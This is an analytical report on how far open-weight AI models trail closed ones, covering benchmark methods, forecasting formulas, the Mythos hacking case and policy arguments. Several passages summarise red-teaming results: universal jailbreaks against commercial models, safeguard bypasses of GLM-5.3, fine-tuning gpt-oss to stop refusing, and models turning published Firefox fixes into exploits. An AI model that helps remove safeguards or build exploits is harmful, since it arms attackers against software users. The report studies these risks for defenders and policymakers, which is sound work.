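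Testing open-weight models at high effort makes them look closer to closed models than they seem to people who use a lower effort setting. The loss of quality at the lower setting may be small, since users quoted by Morph said that turning GLM-5.2 down from "Max" to "High" cut its token use by a factor of 2 to 2.5 and changed little else. People who leave it on Max have to wait longer. One user watched the model reason for more than 15 minutes about a single programming task, a delay that would not affect a benchmark score based only on whether the answer was right.

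The harness can also change a score. The instruction from Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores in CAISI's tests only told the model how to lay out its answers. With it, GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3% on the three tests, compared with 98.4% for GPT-5.5, and the increase from the instruction was several times that gap. A user who doesn't know about such an instruction, or who runs GLM-5.2 in software designed for Claude, will get worse results than the developer did.

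Closed developers can tune a model and its harness together, though not all do it equally well. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI's Codex was crude compared with Claude Code when GPT-5.2 came out. CAISI gives every model the same simple harness, so its tests don't capture this advantage, and the lag that users experience may be longer than the one CAISI measures.

Users' experience of an open-weight model also depends on who runs it. Artificial Analysis listed eight outside companies offering GLM-5.2 at release, and they may run it differently. At its original precision, the model stores each of its 744 billion parameters in two bytes and needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Rounding each parameter to one byte halves the memory needed but can introduce errors.

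CAISI used the one-byte version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. CAISI's results on two tests still matched Z.ai's, so this amount of compression probably does little harm on exam questions. A host that compresses the model further, or sets it up incorrectly, could do more harm. Such faults make open-weight models look worse to that host's customers and in private tests run through it.

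Customers of a closed model get whatever its developer adds, including the filters that CAISI had switched off for its capability tests. These filters rarely interfere with office work or programming, but a biologist might get more help from K3 than from Fable, even if Fable is better at biology.

### How much each cause explains

The effect of task type has the best support, because AISI and CAISI each changed the tasks and kept most other things the same. For GLM-5.2, task type changed the estimated lag by two to three months. Why it matters is less clear, since training on checkable tasks, distillation and a shortage of customer data would all make a model's performance uneven in similar ways.

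Training aimed at benchmarks can explain at most about four months of lag on average, which is the difference between the lag measured on private tests and on public ones. It probably explains less, because that difference has other causes too. Two months is a reasonable guess. A tester could get a better estimate by writing new questions in exactly the style of a public benchmark and comparing how much each model's score falls.

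The only measurements of distillation are the closed companies' counts of exchanges. The effects of distillation and customer data on the lag are conjecture. Moonshot could measure the effect of distillation by training a model twice, with and without Claude's answers, but it has little reason to publish the result.

The evidence on test settings comes mostly from single cases, and some of the effects are large. In Lyptus Research's hacking tests, raising the token limit fivefold improved one closed model by as much as ten months of progress. The effect largely cancels out when both models get the same limit, but not when a developer compares its own model at maximum effort with a rival at a lower setting. Settings could account for most of the difference between one company's launch chart and one user's week of poor results. They are less likely to explain GLM-5.2's six-month lag on CAISI's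 tests, because CAISI ran it at maximum effort with the settings Z.ai recommended.

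## Forecasting when open-weight models reach a given capability

The simplest forecast takes the date on which a closed model reached a level and adds the lag:

T_open = T_closed + L.

Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of this method because people spent much of 2026 arguing about when an open-weight model would match it. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and kept it from general release because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Opus 4.6, the company's latest public model at the time, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands and also write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in.

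| Lag assumed | Where the figure comes from | Forecast for a Mythos-level open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI's average on public benchmarks | 7 August 2026 |
| 7 months | Upper end of AISI's range for hacking | 7 November 2026 |
| 10 months | Upper end of the range for private tests | 7 February 2027 |
| 8 to 12 months | Mollick's estimate for coding, June 2026 | 7 December 2026 to 7 April 2027 |

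### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

The first claims of a match came in June, ten weeks after the announcement. SecureWorld's *Alert* put GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities. The comparison rested mainly on one kind of flaw, in which a website fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the record they ask for. GLM-5.2's F1 score, which rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms, was about 39%, and Cyber Security News lists 32 to 37% for Mythos. But Mythos Preview stood out mostly for building exploits, and GLM-5.2 did not fully exploit any of the 41 vulnerabilities in ExploitBench.

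GLM-5.3 is a much more serious candidate. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on 14 August that Z.ai compared it with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead on CyberGym, with 84.5% to 83.8%, and well behind on ExploitBench, with 54.4% to 78.0%. CyberGym may be too close to saturation for the small lead to mean much. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 still scored far higher than GLM-5.2, which got only 24% when the British and American institutes tested it.

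The best evidence for a match comes from Firefox. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) described tests in which Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed vulnerabilities, including some in Firefox, into working exploits within hours, a job that used to take weeks. Ament, Edelman and Barry then gave GLM-5.3 a similar job in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026). Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before users receive the update, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. GLM-5.3 did this on its own for six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have read users' files just by getting them to open a web page.

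Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview therefore depends on what counts as a match. The times below run from 7 April to the release of each model's weights. Moonshot had promised its weights for 27 July, and Z.ai released its weights around 28 August.

| What counts as a match | Best open-weight result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Completing AISI's 32-step network attack at least once in ten attempts | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Just under 4 months |
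| Reproducing known vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | GLM-5.3: slightly ahead of Mythos 5 | Nearly 5 months |
| Turning published Firefox fixes into exploits | GLM-5.3: six releases | Nearly 5 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3: 160; Mythos Preview: 165 | Not by mid-October |
| Completing the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Not by July |

People on opposite sides of the argument about open models agree that GLM-5.3 has reached roughly this level. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the company had warned in April that such abilities would soon spread. But Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, also treats GLM-5.3 as the model that crossed the threshold, although he thinks Anthropic exaggerated the danger. He says he is not a security expert.

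A predicted lag of four months was slightly too short for exploit-building, and ten months was much too long. Even seven months may have been too short for open-weight models to match Mythos Preview's reliability across many kinds of attack. The period Mollick predicted has not yet begun, so his estimate looks too long for hacking, though he made it for coding.

### When the clock starts and stops

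All these figures count from the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the model existed earlier. *Quick thoughts about Mythos* quotes Ryan Greenblatt on what would have happened if Anthropic had released it as an open-weight model in February, which implies that Anthropic had it by then. Most published estimates of the lag would exclude Mythos Preview because the public could not use it. The first publicly available model to score above GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April.

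The end date is also debatable. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, released the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with security companies it had vetted. With no difference in the models' abilities, the lag is 3.7 months if counted from GPT-5.5 to the announcement, or six to seven months if counted from February to the release of the weights.

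A two-week delay in releasing weights hardly matters, but delays could grow. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified holding back weights on safety grounds. If Chinese developers began to hold back their best hacking models for three months, the lag would grow by three months even if their research kept pace.

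The closed model named in a forecast can also change. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anyone who forecast in April when an open-weight model would "match Mythos Preview" would need to say which version they meant.

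An open-weight model may still be too large to run on a home computer. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than a gaming graphics card can hold. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 below. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. If that still holds, a home computer could run a model about as capable as Mythos Preview by about April 2027, though a general index may be a poor guide to hacking ability.

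### Jumps and uneven abilities

Adding the usual lag works best when closed models improve steadily. Mythos Preview came early: Epoch AI estimated that its hacking ability was about seven months ahead of the trend. Suppose that open-weight models keep following the old trend, *L* months behind, and that a closed model arrives *J* months ahead of it. Then

T_open = T_closed + J + L.

If *J* is seven months and *L* is four, an open-weight model would match the capability on 7 March 2027. Epoch AI's interval for *J*, 3 to 13 months, would put the date between November 2026 and September 2027.

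At least in building exploits, GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than this calculation predicts, so open-weight models also made a jump. One reason is probably that Anthropic's methods were not unique. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Mythos Preview, and it scored within three points of that model on the cyber index. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 specifically on security tasks. The lag in a particular skill can shrink quickly when a trailing developer invests in it.

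It is also hard to tell a one-time jump from a faster trend while it is happening. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. If this was a one-time jump, open-weight developers have one extra gain to match, but they will have to speed up to keep the lag from growing if closed models continue to improve at the new pace.

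A forecast that holds for one skill can also fail for another. In August, GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on the software test FrontierSWE, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Fable 5 was then two months old. But GLM-5.3 scored close to zero on Surge AI's tax assignments, so the Mythos case is little help in forecasting when an open-weight model will be able to prepare tax returns.

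Better software around an existing model can bring the date forward. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on breaking into networks. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) reports that Mythos scored 80 and a Claude Sonnet model scored 13, but that Sonnet performed about as well as Mythos once the testers connected it to an attack harness. Sonnet is a closed model, but a harness could be built for an open-weight one too.

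### A forecast that came due

In June 2026, Dborin (2026) found that the lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data, when extended, reached zero around 3 December 2026, the date used in the paper's title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*.

Dborin, the founder of Doubleword, did not believe the forecast of parity by Christmas, because the average lag across his 18 measures had stayed at just under five months. Data from the same firm could therefore support either that forecast or one of no change.

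Open-weight models had not reached parity by 3 December, when Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The forecast that the lag would stay at five months was closer, but nearly two months too long. A month earlier, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, the measured lag was 64 days, which is slightly closer to zero than to five months. A forecast about the lag should therefore name the day of measurement or use an average over several months.

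Raschka also used the Progress Index, whereas Dborin had extended a line on the Intelligence Index. Nobody can check Dborin's forecast on the same version of that index, because Artificial Analysis has since replaced it with one that shows a much wider gap. If the tests had stayed the same, the measured gap might have come much closer to zero, even though the open-weight models available to users would have been no better.

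There were already signs in June that the narrowing came partly from the index. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* drew a similar chart using the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the sudden fall towards zero at the end did not appear. Its author suspected that the original chart did not account for scores flattening out near the top of a test.

### When the two groups improve at different rates

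Dborin's straight line treats the lag as if it shrank by itself. It is more informative to ask how fast each group is improving. In Mozilla's fit to METR's data, closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months (*D_c*) and open-weight models' every 3.9 (*D_o*). The closed horizon is 1.74 times as long (*R*), or 0.8 of a doubling ahead. Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months is backward-looking, so it depends on the closed doubling time. The forward-looking lag depends on the open-weight one:

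forward-looking lag = D_o × log₂ R = 3.9 × 0.8 = 3.1 months.

Open-weight models are improving faster than closed ones, so they will need only 3.1 months to reach today's closed level. Adding the measured lag to today's date would therefore give a forecast more than a month too late. If open-weight models improved more slowly than closed ones, the forecast would be too early.

The gap in doublings shrinks each month by the difference between the two growth rates, so

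time to parity = log₂ R / (1/D_o − 1/D_c) = 0.8 / (0.256 − 0.182) ≈ 11 months.

This number is very unstable because it comes from a division. In the next table, the ratio stays at 1.74 and only the doubling times change. The 4.7 months in the fifth row is AISI's February estimate for hacking, used here to show the effect of a faster trend for closed models.

| Closed models double every | Open-weight models double every | Forward-looking lag | Time to parity |
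|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3.9 months | 3.1 months | 11 months |
| 5.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.6 months | 20 months |
| 5.5 months | 5.5 months | 4.4 months | Never |
| 5.5 months | 7 months | 5.6 months | Never, and the lag grows |
| 4.7 months | 3.9 months | 3.1 months | 18 months |
| 4 months | 3.9 months | 3.1 months | About 10 years |

Small errors in the estimated doubling times can move the predicted date of parity from next summer to the 2030s. They have much less effect on the forward-looking lag, which is how long open-weight models will take to match today's closed models. Forecasts of that lag are therefore far more reliable than forecasts of when the gap will disappear.

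The open-weight doubling time is doubtful for other reasons besides the small number of models behind it. Mozilla describes its fit as a simplified reproduction. METR's open-weight results also date from 2025, when open-weight developers learned to train reasoning models, a gain they can make only once. These developers may also improve quickly because they are behind. They know which methods worked, they can buy last year's training environments cheaply, and they can train on a stronger model's outputs. Most of these advantages would shrink as the gap closed, so their progress would probably slow towards the closed laboratories' pace before they caught up.

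### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Closed laboratories have far more computing power, but that does not necessarily make the lag grow. Lambert wondered in February whether it had bought them only small margins because performance rises with the logarithm of computing power. If so, a developer with a fixed fraction of the leaders' computing power would stay a fixed time behind them. With *k* times as much computing power at the frontier, and the frontier's computing power growing *g*-fold a year, the resulting lag is

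12 × log k / log g months.

If *g* is 4, a developer with half the leaders' computing power would be six months behind, and one with a quarter would be a year behind. The lag would lengthen only if the ratio between the two groups worsened, for example because the United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports or because the closed companies' revenue let them build data centres that nobody else could afford. Better training methods can offset a shortage of chips, so the formula describes only one part of the lag.

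Funding could lengthen or shorten the lag. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that cheap, capable open models will turn AI models into a commodity and ruin the closed laboratories' profit margins. That would leave the leaders less to spend on staying ahead. But open-weight developers also have a funding problem, because other companies can sell access to their models and keep the revenue. DeepSeek's price increase in August, which Mozilla counts as the first by an open-weight developer, may be a sign of that pressure. Governments could provide the missing funding. Lambert expects many countries to turn to open models because they have no other way to get started in AI.

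Limits on distillation should lengthen the lag, but it is unclear by how much. Cyber Security News reports that American export controls have suspended foreign access to Mythos and Fable. In February Lambert wrote that open models kept up in large part by constantly distilling the best closed models available, but he expected distillation to matter less as developers relied more on reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 supports that expectation. Z.ai could hardly have trained it on the outputs of Mythos Preview, which only Anthropic's chosen partners could use, although it could have used those of GPT-5.5, which was on general sale.

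If Anthropic and OpenAI kept more of their best models private, the lag on most indices would shrink, because those indices include only models the public can use. But the true lag might grow, since rivals would have fewer strong models to distil.

Open-weight developers could also stop releasing weights. On Raschka's index, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so much of the current lag depends on decisions by a few Chinese companies. If they all stopped, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available, because nobody can recall published weights. The lag would grow until another developer released a better open-weight model, and would probably settle at around six months, where Amazon's Ergo is now. Events in 2026 have mostly favored continued releases. Mozilla wrote in September that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights and Washington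 had debated and rejected a ban, all within six weeks.

### What forecasters expect

Lambert forecast that open models would lag by six to nine months. He thought they could take the lead only through a fundamental innovation, such as a method that made training a hundred times cheaper or let many developers combine parts of their models. He thought this was most likely to happen in China, because its laboratories build openly on each other's work. So far, the lag on the Progress Index has been shorter than he forecast, while the lag on CAISI's general tests and in experienced users' reports has been within or close to his range.

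Booz Allen expects models to catch up faster, at least in hacking. According to CBINEWS, it forecasts that most of the other 17 models it tested will reach Mythos's level within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. Half of the 18 models were Chinese. Mythos scored 80, and the next-best scores were 49 for Grok 4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol, both closed, so most of the field would have to gain more than 30 points in half a year. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen uses the result to argue for faster American investment in AI for both attack and defence, and it sells that kind of work. The company has since added tests of newer models, which replace some of the original rankings. The forecast seems too bold for models on their own, but less so for models with a good attack harness.

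AISI declined to predict whether the lag in hacking would change. The Mythos forecasts missed by a lot in both directions, so a range of about three to nine months is reasonable for open-weight models to match the next closed model's general abilities. The estimate should be longer for long, unsupervised work and shorter for any skill that a well-funded open-weight developer has chosen to train.

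## Safety arguments that depend on the size of the lag

People use the lag to argue about how long defenders have, whether a new open-weight release adds to the danger, what safeguards on closed models achieve, and whether governments should regulate downloadable weights. An estimate of the lag that is cautious in one of these arguments can be reckless in another. For defenders, a lag of three to nine months may be plenty of time to fix a web browser but far too little to replace a water company's control systems.

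### Time for defenders to prepare

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block requests and ban users. A developer permanently gives up these options when it publishes a model's weights, as AISI explained in its July 2026 study of hacking. While a dangerous ability exists only in closed models, defenders can use those models to find and repair weaknesses. The lag therefore gives them 4 to 7 months to prepare, according to AISI's figures.

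The lag helps defenders only if they get the closed model early, its safeguards hold in the meantime, and repairs reach users before open-weight models catch up. Anthropic tried to give defenders early access through Project Glasswing, which offered Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organisations instead of the public. Fasano and colleagues say participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and better techniques for steering them and filtering their output, so access alone would probably have achieved less.

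Defenders have to install fixes as well as find bugs. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If a hospital could use a similar closed model only from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and needed 120 days to test and install an update on all its equipment, somebody would have seven days to find the flaw and write the fix. For a browser that updates itself, nearly the whole period before GLM-5.3's release would be available for that work. The software developer jyn, who warned in September that Glasswing was running out of time, thought deploying the fixes was the hard part that remained.

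Overestimating the lag is more dangerous for defenders than underestimating it. Defenders who expect ten months to prepare but get five will be half finished, while the opposite error only makes them hurry unnecessarily. They should plan around the earliest date on which an open-weight model might manage a particular kind of attack, which can come well before open-weight models match the frontier overall. AISI's figure of four months for short tasks suits this purpose better than the longer lags found on private tests.

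### Adding little to what is already available

A developer deciding whether to publish weights has to consider how much danger the release would add. If attackers can already download a model nearly as good, this marginal risk is small, even if the total risk is large. Companies use this reasoning in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them. OpenAI had to announce the change and stay stricter than the rival. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same year, reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

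When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it relied partly on marginal risk. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it considered whether attackers could train the model to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology or hacking. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

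In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained their own model as an attacker might, assuming the attacker had technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to solve biology problems with a web browser and 264 hacking puzzles with a command line.

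The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 on one of four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. Before retraining, some other open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the tests. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the retrained model beat DeepSeek's R1 by about 3 to 5 points. On hacking tests it scored below o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High capability level in either field.

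The researchers did not retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. This strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little. But DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba had released the versions used for comparison only in the ten weeks or so before gpt-oss. If OpenAI had published the same weights that spring, gpt-oss might have seemed to add more.

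Wallace and colleagues also warn that small gains add up. If seven releases a year each raise the open frontier by 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, every developer can truthfully say that its model added little. But open-weight models will have gained 14 points by the end of the year, as much as the closed frontier gains in that time. Developers can avoid this problem only if they also compare each new model with a fixed level of danger.

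For this argument, underestimating the lag is more dangerous than overestimating it. Training aimed at benchmarks might make existing open-weight models appear to match the closed frontier when they are eight months behind. A company could then release the weights of a model that does match the frontier, believing that attackers already have an equivalent, and give them eight months of progress at once. The comparison should therefore use private tests and realistic misuse tasks, with equal effort spent on the new model and existing open-weight models.

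### What safeguards and slowdowns can buy

For the biology comparison, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, as a stand-in for what attackers could get from a closed model by tricking it. This is more realistic for some companies' models than for others. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that did not work on safeguarded Claude models, though Anthropic was testing its own product. Even when safeguards fail, a closed developer can repair the weakness for all its users once it knows about it.

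No matter how good a closed model's safeguards are, an attacker can wait for an equally capable open-weight model. After Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that most ideas in AI policy and safety assume there are only a few companies, with closed models that somebody can control. He thought that publishing weights like K3's would completely change this.

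If Clark is right, a safeguard delays each kind of misuse only by the length of the lag, but it continues to keep attackers several months behind the best models. The value of this head start depends on what defenders do with it. The security researcher Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restricting closed models for everyone wastes it. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on services that monitor them when they can download a model only a few months behind and remove its safety training. He would make the hacking abilities of closed models widely available to defenders, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

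A slowdown by the closed laboratories has a similar limit. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to "pace the frontier", out of concern that safety work was not keeping up with capabilities. Suppose closed laboratories would reach some dangerous level on a certain date and open-weight developers *L* months later. The closed laboratories pause for *P* months, which also delays the open-weight developers by a fraction *d* of that time. The preparation window is then

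L − (1 − d)P.

The table assumes a lag of six months.

| Length of pause | Window if open-weight developers carry on as before (d = 0) | Window if the pause delays them half as much (d = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 6 months | None | 3 months |
| 9 months | None, and open-weight models get there 3 months before closed ones | 1.5 months |

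If open-weight developers continue at their current pace, a six-month pause by closed developers delays the danger by six months but eliminates the period when defenders would have had the closed model to themselves. A longer pause adds no further delay. Pausing delays the danger much more if open-weight developers depend on closed developers' outputs and methods, which is one reason why it matters how much distillation contributes to Chinese models.

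A government that overestimates the lag will rely on a pause or a filter for longer than it works. One that underestimates the lag may dismiss safeguards as futile when they could have held back a dangerous ability for another six months. The relevant figure is how far open-weight models will trail closed ones in the dangerous skill. Past data may be a poor guide to this, because a pause would change how fast open-weight developers progress.

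### Models that disappoint users

Experienced users find open-weight models less robust than their scores imply, but it doesn't follow that the models are also less dangerous. The White House came close to drawing that conclusion in an April 2026 memorandum, which said that models distilled without permission only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

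Whether the conclusion holds depends on how much a failed attempt matters to the user. An office worker will soon give up on an assistant that succeeds 30% of the time. Someone looking for a way to break a program can run the same assistant ten times on a private copy and let a computer check the results. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 97%. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview therefore failed about seven times out of eight, which would be unacceptable in a colleague, but Anthropic still thought it too dangerous for general release.

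Retries help less when a model keeps failing for the same reason. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought a well-funded attacker might make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

A simple model shows why being noticed matters so much. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *q* of alerting the defenders and ending the attack, the chance of getting in before that happens is

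p / (p + (1 − p)q).

| Success rate per attempt | No failure raises an alarm | 5% of failures do | 50% of failures do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100%, given enough attempts | 69% | 18% |
| 60% | 100%, given enough attempts | 97% | 75% |

The two success rates are roughly those of Kimi K3 and the best closed models on AISI's simulated network, which nobody monitors. The less reliable model eventually gets into an unguarded target, but the more reliable one succeeds about four times as often against a well-guarded target. Users' complaints about open models' robustness therefore offer some reassurance to an organisation that monitors its network closely, but very little to one whose software attackers can study in private.

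Attackers can also make up for a model's weaknesses by building a better harness, training the model on attacks, or supervising it and correcting its mistakes, as programmers do. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to manage teams of hacking agents this way, on private hardware where no provider can watch them.

In the gpt-oss study, extra training raised biology scores considerably, mainly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web, but it barely changed the hacking scores. Most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Ordinary users complain about the same faults, so for a 2025 model attempting hacking tasks, disappointing daily use did coincide with limited danger.

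Reports of real attacks don't settle the question, because it would be hard to tell from them whether criminals were using open-weight models a little or a lot. In June, Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its limits. Blanco cites Lambert's observation of 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. By the end of the month, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures had people talking of a "Black October", and Lambert was asking whether he had been wrong about the risk. But defenders disclose vulnerabilities too, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with a provider.

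### Testing for the danger itself

Anyone worried about a particular attack can test directly whether an open-weight model can carry it out. Ament and colleagues did this with Firefox, and GLM-5.3 succeeded against every version they tried. They imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, who could use only the information available when each version came out. The model had up to 48 hours to find an attack, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

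This result doesn't depend on knowing which closed model GLM-5.3 matches. If Anthropic released a model twice as good tomorrow, the lag would grow and Firefox users would be no safer. The test also shows a risk in hurrying to use the preparation window, because each fix defenders publish can help attackers too. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then to release them faster.

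A threshold test has to specify the attacker's budget, time and information, and how often the attack must work. Each attack on Firefox cost about $1,000, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, including the work of building a realistic test environment. A tester who stopped after spending $10,000 might have concluded that Firefox was safe. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so the same attack might fail today.

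Failure in such a test is weaker evidence than success. The researchers spent about another $100,000 on computing for similar attacks on Google's Chrome, but the attacks did not work. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger open-weight models. They noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due within days, might be better at this kind of work.

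The lag is still useful for predicting when open-weight models will cross a threshold that closed ones have already crossed. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working exploits for 8 of them. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These figures are not comparable with Epoch's, because Anthropic gave the model individual fixes while Epoch let GLM-5.3 use any fix in a version. If testers ran the same set of dangerous tasks on every leading closed model, defenders could forecast when open-weight models would succeed by adding the lag for that skill to the date of the first closed-model success. Rerunning the tasks on each strong open-weight release would show whether the forecast was right.

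### How little is known about biology

Few public tests of this kind cover biology. AISI says its hacking results can't be used to infer other abilities. SaferAI's evaluation, which put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind, included biology. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both research and weapons, but it doesn't give a separate lag for biology.

OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology. A lag of 4 to 10 months would put an open-weight equivalent between November 2025 and May 2026. If SaferAI is right, GLM-5.2 had probably passed that level when it came out in June 2026, at least on computer-based tests.

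Making a biological weapon is a physical process, so tests made up of questions may be a poor guide to it. After retraining, gpt-oss beat the expert baseline on long written answers about the stages of creating a threat, but it did not match experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. One of OpenAI's tests was based on 52 procedures that scientists had used but not published in that form. That makes the test harder to pass from reading alone, but it still consists of questions.

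Nobody can responsibly run the biological equivalent of the Firefox test, because a success would produce something dangerous. Researchers could instead measure whether novices do harmless laboratory work better with a model than without one, but the models may be out of date by the time such trials finish. In the meantime, people who prepare for outbreaks should assume a short lag in biology. A developer has weak grounds for saying that releasing its weights adds no biological risk unless it has done at least the kind of testing that OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

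### Rules for open weights in late 2026

People draw three different conclusions about regulation from the size of the lag. If open-weight models are far behind, rules for them can seem unnecessary, because society will already have dealt with each danger when it appeared in a closed model. If they are close behind, some people consider rules urgent and others futile. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls advanced Chinese AI systems a serious and growing threat to American security. It counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight systems. Saxe has a similar view of the lag but wants American laboratories to publish more weights, because he thinks it would be very risky for them to abandon that market.

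None of these conclusions follows from the lag alone. An ability that was dangerous in a closed model a year ago is still dangerous in an open-weight model today if the targets have not improved their defences. A short lag makes national rules futile only if developers in other countries are ahead. The United States is roughly in that situation now, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and attackers could still use them if American weights were banned. Rules that China also adopted would achieve more, and Z.ai's two-week delay for safety testing suggests that this may be possible.

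Governments that overestimate the lag could ignore open-weight models until a dangerous one is already on thousands of computers, while those that underestimate it could ban models that pose little risk. The first mistake is harder to reverse than an unnecessary ban, because a government cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

American policy treats open and closed models differently. An executive order of June 2026 allows the government to examine certain models during the 30 days before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. On 4 August, officials showed the leading companies a framework for these reviews. Testing is voluntary and covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Wall Street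 Journal, 2026). Open-weight models from American companies are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026), although Xinhua says officials might review them later if they made a breakthrough. In September, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

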